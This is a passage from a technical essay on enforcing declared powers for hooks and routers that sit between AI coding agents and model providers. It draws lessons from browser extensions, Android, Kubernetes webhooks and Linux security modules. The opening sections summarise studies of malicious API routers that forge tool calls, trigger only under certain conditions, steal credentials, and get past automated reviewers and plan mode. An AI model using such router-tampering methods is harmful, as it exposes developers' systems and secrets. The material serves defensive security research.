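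The researchers counted a router as malicious only if it changed a tool call into a command or a software package that an attacker controlled. Nine routers did this, one paid and eight free. The researchers also sent planted credentials through the routers to see whether anyone would use them. After 17 of the free routers had carried a planted key for Amazon's cloud service, somebody used the key. Another free router led to the theft of less than $50 worth of cryptocurrency. The routers' operators may not have committed all of these thefts, because one router often passes requests to another and the user can see only the first.

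Two of the nine malicious routers hid their behaviour until certain conditions were met. One altered nothing until it had handled 50 requests. The other acted only when the agent was approving its own actions and the project used Rust or Go. A customer who tried either router with ten harmless questions would have found nothing wrong. Nine is a minimum, because other routers may have had conditions that the tests never met.

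The sample doesn't represent all routers. Most of it came from Chinese-language shops and communities, two software templates accounted for most of the free services, and the study left out routers that companies run for their own staff. The share of paid routers that are malicious is also very uncertain. Even if the 28 paid routers had been a random sample, finding one malicious router would be consistent with a true rate from about 0.1% to 18%.

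The researchers also set up badly secured routers as decoys. Strangers found these and sent other people's traffic through them, including 440 sessions of the coding agent Codex and 99 credentials. In 401 of the sessions, the agent was running commands without asking for approval. If the decoys had been malicious, nobody would have had a chance to stop an altered command in those sessions.

A smaller study from November 2026, *What the Middleman Delivers* by Wu, Zhao and colleagues, tested 20 services that sell access to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. It found no malicious additions in 3,332 replies to requests for code and installation instructions. The researchers chose services with English websites and ordinary card or PayPal payments, which are a different part of the market. They also sent single, harmless requests without secrets, which might not have triggered a router that attacks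 only during autonomous coding sessions.

They did find other signs that routers were using powers they hadn't advertised:

- Four services returned tool calls although the request had switched tools off. There were 30 such calls, 24 of them from one service, and none when the researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later. The official services returned none in either round.
- For one identical question, three services reported about 4,400 tokens of input (tokens are the units of text that providers charge for), while the official service reported 36. The services may have added hidden instructions, or they may have counted wrongly.
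- Nine services gave answers that differed measurably from those of the official model. They may have sent some requests to a cheaper model, although changed instructions could have had the same effect.

In hook terms, these look like substituting a result, adding context and redirecting. Wu and colleagues can't say who was responsible in each case because they saw only what the client receives.

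### What agents do with altered replies

A malicious router does harm only if the agent acts on what it sends. In *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (July 2026), Fu, Li and colleagues tested whether Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode would do so. They recorded the model's replies while an agent worked on a real programming task, then played the recording back with one harmful tool call added or substituted. Because everything else stayed the same, any difference in what the agent did came from the altered reply.

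The researchers tested 400 harmful calls on each of three tasks, for 1,200 runs per setting. The agents denied none of the harmful calls, whichever of four methods the researchers used to disguise them. In some versions, the router also rewrote the model's explanation to match the new command, so even a careful reader would have found the two consistent.

This result applies to agents working without supervision. The researchers left out Claude Code's default mode, in which a person confirms actions, because they wanted to test automated behaviour. The modes they tested included Claude Code's plan mode, which is supposed to let the agent read files but not change them. Fu and colleagues found that plan mode relies on instructions to the model, so it didn't stop a call that the router had written. This helps explain why read-only modes did so well in the tests by Zhu and colleagues, where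 the model wrote all its own calls.

Modes with an automatic reviewer failed instead because the review request travelled through the same router as everything else, which exposed the reviewer to the same tampering. Obsidian Security's callback had exploited this arrangement in LiteLLM.

The altered runs mostly looked normal afterwards. Claude Code's task completion rate fell by less than one percentage point with two of the four models tested and by about seven points with the other two. A developer who only checked that the tests passed would have had little reason to suspect anything.

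Fu and colleagues then added two defences to Claude Code. The first, a list of permitted web domains and packages, blocked between 31% and 44% of the harmful calls, depending on how the router had disguised them. The second, a reviewer model that the agent contacted directly rather than through the router, blocked between 39% and 64%. It also blocked harmless calls, which made up about half of all blocked calls with the worst reviewer model.

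Liu and colleagues had better results with a similar list, which blocked all their harmful samples and 1% of harmless commands. But they had written the samples themselves. A simulated attacker who knew about the list got past it every time, for example by placing the harmful program on a permitted domain.

### What a remote router's declaration is worth

Suppose a router publishes a manifest declaring that it will only choose between three models and never change a message. If a local hook made the same declaration and then returned a rewritten command, the scaffolding could discard the rewrite. With a remote router, the scaffolding receives only the finished reply and has no original to compare it with, so it can't tell a correctly formatted forged tool call from a real one. The manifest doesn't limit what the router can do, though it may still matter in a contract or a lawsuit.

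The client can enforce a small part of the manifest by itself. If its request turned tools off, it can reject any tool call in the response. Wu and colleagues recommend this, along with checking every command and destination before running anything. These checks catch calls that the request didn't allow, but they can't catch an allowed command whose package name has been changed.

Testing the router from outside is also unreliable. Wu and colleagues simulated a service that secretly replaced some of GPT-6 Astra's answers with answers from a cheaper model, GPT-6 Luna. Their test detected the substitution in only 4% of the simulations when the service replaced a quarter of the answers, and in 78% when it replaced half. A router could therefore use a different model from the one promised quite often before a customer had good evidence of it.

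One proper solution is for the model provider to sign its replies. Liu and colleagues propose a signature that covers the model's name, the tool, its arguments, and a random number that the client chooses for each request. If the router changed the command, the signature would no longer match, and the random number would stop the router from reusing an old reply. According to *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, the researchers knew of no major provider that offered such signatures. Signatures also don't stop a router from reading secrets. Unless they cover the request too, a router could add its own instructions to the user's question and pass on a genuine reply to the altered version.

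The other solution is to verify the router itself. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, June 2026) proposes a router called AEGIS that needs no help from the provider. AEGIS puts the code that handles readable messages into an enclave, a protected area of a computer that the computer's owner can't read or change. The hardware issues an attestation, a signed statement with a fingerprint of the code running inside.

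The operator publishes the source code, and the client, or someone the client trusts, reads it and builds it to find out what the fingerprint should be. At the start of each session, a small program on the client's machine compares the expected fingerprint with the one in the attestation and sends nothing if they differ. A check after the first request would be too late to protect the secrets in that request.

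The code inside the enclave forwards each request and reply unchanged, and it can send them only to addresses that are part of the verified code. The operator's ordinary software, which runs outside the enclave, still chooses the account and bills the customer, but it refers to destinations by name and never handles the messages.

This adds little delay compared with the time a model typically takes to answer, which is about a second. The median delay for a small request was 5.7 milliseconds, with 2.0 from the enclave and the rest from ordinary forwarding. A 1-megabyte request took an extra 52 milliseconds, and a 4-megabyte request an extra 183. Starting a session adds another 12 milliseconds.

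The enclave has larger drawbacks. It never changes a message, so it can't translate between providers' formats or remove personal data. Somebody also has to review its 851 lines of code, and review the code again whenever it changes. To see whether AI agents could do this, Xie and colleagues planted ten faults in the code. Claude Code found all ten and Codex found eight. Users also have to trust the hardware maker. The operator can still see the size and timing of messages, and earlier researchers have reconstructed some text from that information.

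| What a router might do | Signed replies | Attested router like AEGIS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read the conversation | No protection | The operator sees only sizes, timing and usage |
| Add text to the request | The client notices only if the signature covers the request | The verified code can't do it |
| Change the reply | The client notices | The verified code can't do it |
| Send the request elsewhere | The client notices if the signature identifies the model | The verified code allows only listed destinations |
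| Refuse to deliver | No protection | No protection |

AEGIS comes close to an enforced declaration for a remote component. The published code defines what the router may do, and the client enforces this by sending its messages only to a router running that code. But AEGIS works for a router that does almost nothing to the traffic. If a router has to rewrite messages, attestation can prove which code did the rewriting, but the user still has to decide whether that code is safe.

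### A local router that picks from a list

The problem is much easier to solve when the router only chooses a model, because such a router can run on the user's own machine and never handle the traffic.

```
allowed = ["small-model", "large-model"]

choice = router.choose(task_summary, allowed)
if choice not in allowed:
    choice = "large-model"

send(request, choice)
```

The scaffolding gives the router a short description of the task and the list of permitted models. The router returns a name from the list, and the scaffolding itself sends the request to the provider. If the router returns anything else, the scaffolding ignores it. The declaration "may choose between these two models" then accurately describes what the router can do, and enforcing it takes two lines of code. As with the `veto` function, this holds only if the router runs in a separate process with no other way to reach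 the agent or the network.

Xie and colleagues use the same idea inside AEGIS, where the untrusted software can only name one of three approved destinations. They calculate that each choice can carry at most 1.58 bits of information, the base-2 logarithm of three. A malicious program could signal to an outsider through its choices, but only very slowly.

A local router can't replace a service that people use for its lower price or because they have no direct access to a provider, since their messages have to pass through that service anyway. A local router can also still make bad choices, such as sending every hard problem to the weakest model or a confidential document to the provider the user trusts least. The scaffolding can't detect bad choices, so the list should contain only destinations the user would accept for any request the router handles.

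## What browser extensions and phone apps show about declared permissions

Agent frameworks have little experience with enforced declarations, but web browsers and phones have relied on them for more than fifteen years. A browser extension is a small program that adds a feature to a browser, such as ad blocking or password filling. Like a hook, it is often a stranger's code running inside a more powerful program, and it can read or change what passes between the user and the web. Google gave Chrome's extensions a permission system in 2009, and Android apps declare permissions similarly. Researchers have since measured how much power developers request, how much damage the limits prevent, and how many users read the requests.

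### Chrome's manifest

Every Chrome extension comes with a file called `manifest.json`, where it declares its permissions. According to Google's *Declare permissions*, API permissions let the extension use particular browser functions, such as saving data or reading bookmarks, and host permissions give it access to particular websites. Some functions need both. For instance, an extension with permission to use cookies can read them only for the sites its host permissions cover.

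An extension that adds private notes to a company's documentation might have these entries:

```
"permissions": ["storage"],
"optional_permissions": ["topSites"],
"host_permissions": ["https://docs.example.com/*"],
"optional_host_permissions": ["https://*/*"]
```

Chrome lets this extension save its notes and change pages on docs.example.com. An attacker who took over the extension couldn't use it to read the user's bookmarks, because Chrome never gave the extension the function for reading them.

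The optional entries give the extension nothing at first. It has to request them while it runs, in response to a user action such as clicking a button. Google recommends this for features that only some people use, because the user can then see what the permission is for. A narrower permission, `activeTab`, gives an extension access to the current page until the user leaves it.

Users can also withhold some of the sites an extension requests. Chromium's *Extension Permissions*, a document from the open-source project behind Chrome, explains that the browser then takes the intersection of what the extension requested and what the user granted. If an extension requests google.com/maps and the user allows all of google.com, the extension gets only the maps pages. LiteLLM's gateway applied only the request half of this rule, so its users could gain access to a function just by listing it.

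### How much power programs need and request

Before Chrome, the best-known extensions were Firefox's, which ran with all the user's rights, as most hooks do now. In *Protecting Browsers from Extension Vulnerabilities*, Barth et al. (2010) examined 25 popular Firefox extensions and found that 22 didn't need all these rights. But 19 of the 25 used functions more powerful than their jobs required, which made their rights hard to reduce. If an extension can only save a setting by calling a function that can write any file, it needs permission to write any file. A declaration can only be as narrow as the functions the framework offers. The formatter hook in Claude Code has the same problem, since the event it handles gives it powers it doesn't need. Chrome adopted the design that Barth et al. proposed, with separate permissions for separate functions.

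Developers still request more permissions than their apps need. *Android Permissions Demystified* (Felt, Chin and colleagues, 2011) introduced Stowaway, a tool that finds the functions an Android app calls, works out which permissions those calls require, and compares them with the permissions requested in the app's manifest. About a third of the 940 apps the researchers tested requested permissions they didn't use. The researchers found signs that many of the developers had tried to request the right permissions but made mistakes because Android's documentation was incomplete.

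A similar comparison for Chrome gave a worse result. *Are chrome extensions compliant with the spirit of least privilege?* (Picazo-Sanchez, Ortiz-Martin and colleagues, 2022) analysed 136,018 extensions downloaded in December 2019 and found that only 37.8% had permissions that matched their code. Some of the others requested permissions they didn't need, and some called restricted functions without requesting the permission. *Analysis of insecure configurations in Chrome Web Store extensions* (Silva, Silva and colleagues, 2025) audited 287 extensions and found that many had excessive permissions without a clear reason.

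Over-requesting weakens a declaration but doesn't make it useless, and software can detect much of it. Picazo-Sanchez and colleagues wrote scripts that a store could run on each extension a developer uploads. An agent framework could use a simpler check for control-flow powers, because every answer from a hook passes through the framework. If a hook has declared the power to approve calls but hasn't approved one in three months, the framework could suggest removing that power.

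### Whether the limits contained damage

In *An Evaluation of the Google Chrome Extension Security Architecture* (2012), Carlini, Felt and Wagner tested how well Chrome's design handled faulty extensions. They took the 50 most popular extensions and 50 others chosen at random, watched each one's network traffic, read its source code, and built a working attack for every flaw they reported. They found 70 flaws in 40 extensions, and the popular ones were no safer than the rest.

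In 27 of the extensions, an attacker could take over the core, the part that holds the permissions. Without a permission system, each takeover would have let the attacker do everything the browser can do. With one, 12 of the 27 exposed every website the user visited. Another 8 exposed either private data, such as browsing history, or a few important sites. Of the rest, 3 exposed little of value and 4 exposed nothing. So the permissions substantially reduced the damage in 15 of the 27.

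Chrome applied these limits whether or not users had read the list of permissions. The protection also didn't depend on unusually careful developers, because those with vulnerable extensions had requested no more permissions than the others. Carlini and colleagues had expected developers who ignored basic security advice to be careless with their manifests too, but found no evidence of this.

These results cover honest extensions with mistakes in them. The study left out malicious ones, whose authors would choose permissions to suit an attack.

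Chrome also splits each extension into a content script and a core, and this worked less well. The content script works on web pages and has almost no rights of its own, but it can send messages to the core. Carlini and colleagues examined 61 extensions whose content scripts had no flaw that would let an attacker take them over, and considered what an attacker could do if they were taken over anyway. In 38% of them, the attacker could have used messages to gain some of the core's permissions. In AdBlock, for example, the content script could name a function for the core to run. The developers intended only a few functions to be used, but the core also accepted `eval`, which runs any text as code. This is another case of Hardy's confused deputy, and an agent's filter could cause the same problem if it had few rights but could send requests to a helper with many.

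The study also supports making protections compulsory. In 31 of the 100 extensions, the developer could have avoided at least one flaw by following either of two simple practices, such as using encrypted connections where available. Carlini and colleagues calculated that two bans on unsafe ways of loading code would have prevented 47 of the 50 flaws in extension cores. One of the bans would have broken 79% of the extensions until their developers moved some code into separate files. Chrome later made similar rules mandatory for extensions that used its new features.

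Developers still seem to need such rules. Agarwal, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2025), in *I have no idea how to make it safer*, interviewed 21 extension developers and gave them two programming tasks. They were often aware of the risks, but many lacked the knowledge, time or incentive to deal with them. Claude Code's `onFailure` setting relies on the same kind of developer, who must remember to switch it on to make a security filter fail closed.

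### Prompts that people don't read

Permissions can also help users decide what to install, but the evidence for this is much less encouraging. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) surveyed 308 Android users online and observed 25 others in a laboratory. At the time, Android showed an app's full list of permissions just before installation. Only 17% of the laboratory participants looked at it. Egelman (2012), one of the researchers, reported in a presentation that 42% did not know the permissions existed. In the online survey, 3% of users correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant.

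Android now asks for a sensitive permission when an app first needs it. This gives people more context, but it can lead to many prompts, and people who see too many stop reading them. Google therefore tries to ask as rarely as possible on both Android and Chrome.

Chrome requires fresh consent when an update would give an extension more power than the user has already accepted. But it compares the warnings that go with the permissions rather than the permissions themselves, so several kinds of change take effect without the user being asked. Claude Code did not require fresh consent for new hooks when Li and colleagues attacked it through a plugin update.

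| Change in the update | What Chrome does |
| --- | --- |
| A permission with a new warning, such as access to another website | Disables the extension until the user accepts |
| A permission that has no warning, such as storage | Installs the update without asking |
| A permission that a broader one covers, such as the most-visited sites for an extension that can already read the whole history | Installs the update without asking |
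| A permission that the user once accepted and a later version dropped | Installs the update without asking |
| A new optional permission | Installs the update, and asks when the extension requests the permission |
| New code with the same permissions | Installs the update without asking |

When a new version of an extension drops a permission, users may reasonably think the access is gone, but the developer can take it back later without a prompt. For example, an extension that gives up access to all websites in May can regain it in June. According to *PSA*, a notice to extension developers, Chrome began with version 130 to show users every permission an extension could reclaim this way, though this does not cancel the old grant.

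Android has a broader gap because it groups related permissions. Once a user accepts one permission in a group, an update can add others from it without asking. *Silent Consent, Persistent Risk* (Akanji, Egele and Stringhini, 2026) gives the example of an app that reads text messages to find login codes. An update can add permission to send messages, which could run up charges on the user's phone bill.

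The researchers compared the manifests of successive versions of 2.2 million apps and found that 17% had at some point added a permission in a group they already used. This figure covers opportunities for silent gains, since an app would have gained nothing from a user who had refused the whole group. The researchers also tested all nine groups on Android 16 with small apps of their own, and each time the phone granted the new permission without a prompt. Apps that antivirus programs flagged as malware added such permissions somewhat more often, mainly because they requested more permissions in general, but over 98% of the apps that added them weren't flagged.

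Akanji and colleagues also wrote a program that notifies the user of each silent gain. On one phone with 214 apps, it produced 23 notices in 96 days, or about one every four days. People would probably tolerate that many, though the researchers didn't test whether anyone would read them.

Some apps reached private data without holding the permission for it. Android developers can define their own permissions to protect data that one app offers to others. If the developer doesn't set a protection level, Android grants the permission to any app that requests it. Akanji and colleagues found 307 pairs of apps from different developers in which one app got the other's sensitive data this way. They tested 39 of the pairs with apps that had no sensitive permissions, and all 39 tests succeeded. Twelve exposed contacts, and one exposed medical records. A user who checked the permissions of the app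 receiving the data would have found no request for contacts or medical records, an example of the gap between permission and authority that Miller and Shapiro described.

### From intercepting requests to supplying rules

Most permissions on phones and in browsers are resource powers. The closest thing to a control-flow power is an extension's ability to block web requests, which ad blockers need. When a browser opens a news page, it sends separate requests for text, pictures, advertisements and the trackers that record what people read. An ad blocker stops some of these requests and lets the rest through, much as a filter does with tool calls.

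Under Chrome's older system, Manifest V2, an extension did this with its own code:

```
chrome.webRequest.onBeforeRequest.addListener(
  request => ({ cancel: looksLikeAd(request.url) }),
  { urls: ["<all_urls>"] },
  ["blocking"]
);
```

Chrome paused each request, passed its details to the function, and waited for its result. The developer could put any code in `looksLikeAd`. That code could compare the address with a list, use information from earlier requests, or send a copy of every address to a third party. The function could also redirect a request to a different site.

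Extensions declared the two permissions for intercepting and blocking network traffic, but users had little chance of learning about them. Picazo-Sanchez and colleagues point out that Chrome warned users when an extension wanted to display notifications, but not when it wanted these two permissions. Chrome decides whether an update needs consent by comparing the old and new warnings, so an extension that could already read every page could add both permissions in an update without a prompt.

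Manifest V3, which Google announced in 2018, replaced blocking in code with rules for most extensions. (Extensions that a company installs on its employees' browsers can still use code.) A rule looks like this:

```
{
  "id": 1,
  "action": { "type": "block" },
  "condition": {
    "urlFilter": "||ads.example.com^",
    "resourceTypes": ["script", "image"]
  }
}
```

The extension gives Chrome its rules in advance. When a page requests a script from ads.example.com, Chrome finds the matching rule and blocks the request itself, without running any of the extension's code. Google's *chrome.declarativeNetRequest* gives privacy as the reason for this design, because the extension can block a request without intercepting it or seeing its contents.

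The new system also separates powers that the old one combined. An extension can block requests without having access to the sites involved, but it needs host permissions to redirect requests or change their headers. Observing is also separate from blocking. Thunderbird is an email program that uses the same kind of extensions, and its documentation page *declarativeNetRequest API* lists the warning "Block content on any page" for the blocking permission and "Read your browsing history" for the permission that gives an extension feedback on its rules. For agents, the equivalent powers are vetoing, rewriting and observing, each with its own entry in the manifest.

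*Privacy vs. Profit*, a 2025 study of the change, summarises the dispute between Google and the developers of ad blockers, who objected strongly. Google argued that many extensions had turned malicious and that the new system would be safer and faster. The developers answered that fixed rules would adapt slowly to new kinds of advertisement, and that Chrome might suspend the rest of an extension's code just when it was needed. Critics also noted that Google, which earns money from advertising, would gain from weaker ad blockers.

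Another complaint was the limit on the number of rules. According to Google's *Content filtering*, each extension is guaranteed 30,000 built-in rules, and all of a user's extensions share a pool of 300,000 more. EasyList, the filter list that most ad blockers use, has around 35,000 rules, so a blocker that uses only EasyList already depends on the shared pool. *Agentic AI* (2026) cites earlier research in which about 90% of EasyList's blocking rules went unused in typical browsing, so the limit may be less severe than it looks.

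*Privacy vs. Profit* (2025) then measured the effect using four ad blockers that existed in both versions, including Adblock Plus and uBlock Origin. The researchers ran ten copies of Chrome at the same time. One had no ad blocker, eight each had one version of one blocker, and one had all four of the new versions. Each copy visited 114 websites with advertising, and the researchers repeated this ten times.

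On average, the old and new versions differed by 0.04 blocked advertisements and 1.62 blocked trackers per site, and neither difference was statistically significant. The new version of one blocker, Stands, stopped about 30% more trackers. However, the new versions left more empty boxes where advertisements had been. In 100 side-by-side screenshot comparisons, the boxes appeared only under the new version 14 times and only under the old version twice.

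This is fairly good evidence that the change didn't ruin ad blockers, but it has limits. The browsers visited home pages with default settings from a European address, and the test covered display advertisements, not video. It also compared the blockers at only one time, in late 2024. A difference could appear later if advertisers find formats that rules can't describe.

The gain in safety is also smaller than Google's argument suggests. Under Manifest V3, extensions can still observe network requests in code, as theluckystrike notes in *declarativeNetRequest Permission*, a community guide. An ad blocker that requests only the rule-based permission can't spy on its users this way, but a malicious extension will request more. *Manifest V3 Unveiled* (2024) reports that 290 of the known malicious extensions it converted to the new system, or 56%, could work there with one extra declaration in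 the manifest. Replacing code with rules protects people from components that accept the restriction, but it does little about a component that has other ways to reach the same data.

### Attacks that needed no new permission

Chrome's rule for updates works only if the original grant was narrow. An extension that can read and change every page can also read a password as the user types it. An attacker who takes over the developer's account can publish an update that does this under the manifest's existing permissions, and Chrome will install it without asking anyone.

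Attackers have done this on a large scale. *Passwords and FIDO2 Are Meant To Be Secret* (2025) reports that in 2017 they compromised eight extensions with more than 4.8 million users in total and used them to steal login details. *Beware EviLLM* (2026) reports two later cases. The breach of the security company Cyberhaven was part of a campaign that put malicious code into extensions with 2.6 million users, and the other case affected at least 3.2 million users.

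*Passwords and FIDO2 Are Meant To Be Secret* argues that permissions are still useful in these cases because the attacker can't change the manifest. An attacker who controls the publishing account can in fact upload a new one, but Chrome would then disable the extension until each user accepted any new warning. That would lose the attacker many victims and might well expose the attack, so someone who takes over a notes extension for one website is, in practice, confined to that website. An ad blocker or grammar checker with access to every page is a better target, as well as a more dangerous one, because an attacker who takes it over has no reason to ask for more permissions.

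Some extensions need broad access to do their job. Grammarly, a writing assistant, can't correct text it isn't allowed to read. Help Net Security's *Grammarly and QuillBot are among widely used Chrome extensions* reports on a study by Incogni, which sells privacy services. The study rated Grammarly as unlikely to be malicious but still ranked it high for risk because of how much it can access and how many people use it.

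Permission to read data also doesn't limit what happens to it afterwards. PPC Land's *Your ad blocker is selling your browsing data and its legal* (2026) describes research by the security company LayerX, which found at least 82 Chrome extensions whose privacy policies reserve the right to sell users' data. They can do this without breaking any technical rule, because Chrome has no permission that lets an extension read a page but stops it from sending the text anywhere. Agent frameworks could offer such a permission by cutting a component's process off from the network.

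Stores remove malicious extensions when they find them, but removal is slow and uneven. *Two Heads are Better Than One* (2026) found 11 malicious extensions on Microsoft's store for the Edge browser that Google had already removed from its own. They had nearly 134,000 users and had stayed available for an average of 551 days after Google's removal. Agent plugins also spread through several marketplaces, and a limit on what a plugin can do still applies in those whose operators don't yet know it is malicious.

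### Which lessons apply to agents

The studies that found people pay little attention to permissions looked at ordinary phone users. The people who install hooks are mostly programmers and administrators, who may read more carefully because they have fewer components to judge and more to lose. But Check Point's researchers suspected that developers treat project settings as harmless. There also seem to be no studies of how many developers would read a hook's manifest, so it would be unwise to design a system that depends on them doing so.

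Software can read the declarations, so a company can avoid much of the problem. Chrome lets administrators block any extension that requests a listed permission, so one person's decision can protect thousands of employees who never see a prompt. An administrator of coding agents could similarly forbid any component that both observes tool calls and uses the network. The declaration must be accurate and the framework must enforce it, but the user doesn't have to pay attention.

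Asking for fresh consent when a component gains powers also looks more practical for agents than for phones. If hooks gained powers as often as the apps on Akanji and colleagues' test phone, a developer with 30 hooks would see about one notice a month. Hooks may change faster than apps, but developers could handle more notices than that. The framework should compare individual powers, including those that seem too minor for a warning, and revoke consent for a power once a component drops it. Android's permission groups show the risk of bundling powers. If "control tool calls" were one permission, a filter that could only veto calls could gain the power to approve them in an update without new consent, just as an app that reads messages can gain the power to send them.

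The experience with Manifest V3 applies only partly to agents. Some agent filters could become lists of rules that the scaffolding applies. Claude Code's deny rules already work this way, and a rule can't time out, read the conversation or send data anywhere. However, ad blocking suits rules unusually well because an advertisement usually comes from an address that is already on a list. A dangerous shell command can take many forms, and a list will miss some of them. A filter that must read a script and judge its contents needs code, so it also needs a sandbox and a narrow set of answers it can return.

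A company that sells both a model and the scaffolding around it would have a conflict of interest like Google's, because it would decide what other people's filters and routers may do, including routers that send work to a competitor's model. Users could fairly suspect a restriction on those routers even if it improved security. *Privacy vs. Profit* suggests that such a dispute could be settled by running the old and new versions side by side and publishing how much each one blocks.

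## Interceptors with declared powers in infrastructure software

Server operators have run other people's code in sensitive positions for decades. Kubernetes, Linux and the network proxy Envoy limit what that code can do to a request, each in a different way. All three restrict an interceptor's answers more tightly than most agent frameworks do, and their failures show where such limits tend to break.

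### Kubernetes admission webhooks

Kubernetes runs programs in containers across a group of machines called a cluster. Every change to the cluster, such as starting a new pod (one or more containers that run together), is made through a request to a central program called the API server. An operator can configure the API server to call an outside program, an admission webhook, before storing the change.

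Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* describes two kinds of webhook. A mutating webhook can change the requested object or reject it, and a validating webhook can only accept or reject it. A webhook that rejects pods from unknown sources might have this registration, shortened here:

```
kind: ValidatingWebhookConfiguration
webhooks:
- name: known-sources.example.com
  rules:
  - resources: ["pods"]
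    operations: ["CREATE", "UPDATE"]
  timeoutSeconds: 3
  failurePolicy: Fail
  sideEffects: None
```

The first line is a declaration of control-flow power, and the API server enforces it by accepting changes only from mutating webhooks. Neither mutating nor validating webhooks can approve a request that the user had no right to make, because the API server checks the user's rights before it calls any webhook. `allowed: true` means only that the webhook does not reject the request. gwpl described a hook whose author wanted "allow" to mean the same thing in Claude Code.

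Kubernetes also runs webhooks in a fixed order. Mutating webhooks run first, then the API server checks the changed object, and validating webhooks run last. A validating webhook therefore inspects the version that Kubernetes will store. With Claude Code's mods, by contrast, a filter can inspect a command that a later mod changes.

A mutating webhook can still undo what an earlier one ensured. If one webhook sets a memory limit on every container in a pod and the next adds a container, the new container has no limit. The first webhook can be registered to run again after later changes, but Kubernetes doesn't guarantee that this run will come after the final change, so a rule that must always hold needs a validating webhook.

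The `sideEffects` field concerns dry runs, in which a user tests a change without storing it. If a webhook writes to a database each time it runs, a dry run could leave a real record behind. The API server therefore calls a webhook during a dry run only if its registration states that it has no side effects or that it suppresses them during dry runs. Otherwise, the dry run fails. The API server can't verify this statement, because the webhook runs on its own machine.

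"Mutating" is also a very broad power. Istio manages traffic between programs, and its *Dynamic Admission Webhooks Overview* explains that it uses a mutating webhook to add its own proxy to users' pods. A webhook that only adds a label to each pod registers for the same power, so an attacker who took it over could add a container too. At a sufficient level of detail, the audit log records which webhook changed an object and what it changed, which makes such an attack easier to investigate. Li and colleagues recommended a similar record for hooks that replace a tool's output.

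### When a webhook doesn't answer

If a webhook crashes or times out, the API server rejects the request by default, but the operator can choose `Ignore` to let it through. Most Claude Code hooks have the opposite default. Rejecting the request is a better default for a security check, but it also causes outages.

Suppose a webhook that checks every new pod itself runs in a pod. If its machine fails, Kubernetes tries to start a replacement, but the API server can't reach the webhook to check the new pod and so rejects it. Until someone intervenes, neither the webhook nor any other new pod can start. *Admission Controllers and Webhooks*, a tutorial, warns that a misconfigured fail-closed webhook can disable a cluster in this way. In an outage that the consultancy Jetstack described in 2019, an upgrade stalled because the new API server had to save a setting during startup, and the request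 went to a webhook that didn't respond.

Smaller failures also add up. If a request has to pass ten fail-closed webhooks, each available 99.9% of the time and failing independently, about 1% of requests will fail because a webhook is unavailable.

Kubernetes provides some ways to prevent or recover from these deadlocks. It never runs webhooks on changes to webhook registrations, so an administrator can always delete the registration of a broken webhook. Operators can also exempt the part of the cluster where the webhook runs, or let named people skip the check in an emergency. But each exemption may also give someone a way to bypass the check. According to the Kubernetes documentation, if a webhook selects objects by their labels, users may be able to avoid it by changing the labels.

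For simple checks, an operator can replace the outside program with a rule that the API server evaluates itself. GoLinuxCloud's *Mutating and Validating Admission Webhooks in Operators* notes that this feature became generally available in Kubernetes 1.30. Like Chrome's declarative blocking, it leaves no third-party code to crash or time out.

### Linux modules that can mostly only refuse

The kernel, the core of an operating system, decides whether a program may open a file or use the network. By 2001, several projects, including the US National Security Agency's SELinux, had written stricter access rules for Linux. Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel's development, wanted a general framework so that Linux wouldn't have to choose among them. *Linux Security Modules* (Wright, Cowan and colleagues, 2002) presented the resulting framework, usually called LSM.

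Linux Security Modules (LSM) places hooks inside the kernel, just before the kernel accesses an object such as a file. When a program asks to create a folder, the kernel applies its ordinary permission rules. If they forbid the folder, the kernel returns an error without calling the security module. If they allow it, the kernel calls the module, which can allow or deny the request. After creating the folder, the kernel calls the module again so that the module can label the folder, but this second hook can't affect the outcome.

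Wright and colleagues call hooks like the first one restrictive. An authoritative hook would let the module either deny access the kernel would grant or grant access the kernel would deny. They chose restrictive hooks largely because authoritative ones would have required many more changes to the kernel's code, which in many places stops at the first failed check.

They made one exception, for what Linux calls capabilities. These are separate pieces of the administrator's rights (unrelated to the unforgeable tickets that Hardy proposed), and a program that holds one can do things the ordinary rules forbid. The kernel already checked for capabilities in more than 500 places. LSM passed those checks to the module, which could therefore grant some access that the kernel was about to refuse.

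### The case for authoritative hooks

The computer maker SGI submitted code for authoritative hooks, but Cowan rejected it for LSM's first version in *Authoritative Hooks* (Cowan, 2001). Cowan worried that the change would disturb more of the kernel, might introduce errors into it, and would make modules more likely to undermine the kernel's own rules by accident. In *Re: Authoritative Hooks* (Schaufler, 2001), SGI's Casey Schaufler dismissed these concerns as insignificant beside "the extreme limitations of the restrictive hook scheme" and accused the LSM group of compromising the product to get it accepted.

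One of the two features SGI had in mind was access control lists, which name the individual users who may open a file. Suppose the ordinary rules let only a file's owner read it, and a list adds one colleague. A restrictive module can't grant the colleague access, because the kernel denies the request before it calls the module.

The other was auditing, because some organisations have to record every forbidden attempt, but a restrictive hook never runs on attempts that the kernel refuses first. van de Ven (2006), in *Re: Time to remove LSM*, says that Linux's audit system doesn't use LSM because LSM is unsuitable. Another message in the same thread points out that authoritative hooks wouldn't have been enough, because the kernel never checks permission to open a file that doesn't exist. A hook can therefore be well placed to veto actions but miss attempts that an audit should record. Similarly,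 a Claude Code hook that logs tool calls before they run doesn't record files that the user inserts with an @ sign.

The case for restrictive hooks has become stronger over time. In *Authoritative hooks* (2022), a discussion on the Linux news site LWN, Schaufler wrote that authoritative hooks would have made it impossible to use several modules together, because one might allow access that another denied. Another reader objected that a denial could take precedence, as it does in Amazon's cloud. Schaufler answered that Linux already works like this, and that a module can't grant access that would otherwise be denied. Vetoes from different authors are easy to combine because their order doesn't affect the result, whereas combining approvals requires a rule about whose approval counts.

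LSM limits only the module's answers. The module is ordinary kernel code that can access all of the kernel's memory. Wright and colleagues considered further checks on it "superfluous" because an administrator who loads a security module has already decided to trust its authors' intentions and skill. Like the similar argument about an agent's scaffolding, this reasoning does not account for honest mistakes. Restrictive hooks protect against one kind of mistake, granting access by accident.

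The framework itself can also have flaws. In 2002, Zhang, Edwards and Jaeger used an automated code checker to examine where LSM's developers had placed the hooks. In one case, the kernel had the module check a file, then looked the file up again before acting on it. A program could swap the file between the two steps, and the kernel would then act on a file the module hadn't checked.

### eBPF program types

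eBPF lets an administrator load small programs into the running kernel, for example to count network packets or block connections. It limits the interceptor's code as well as its answers.

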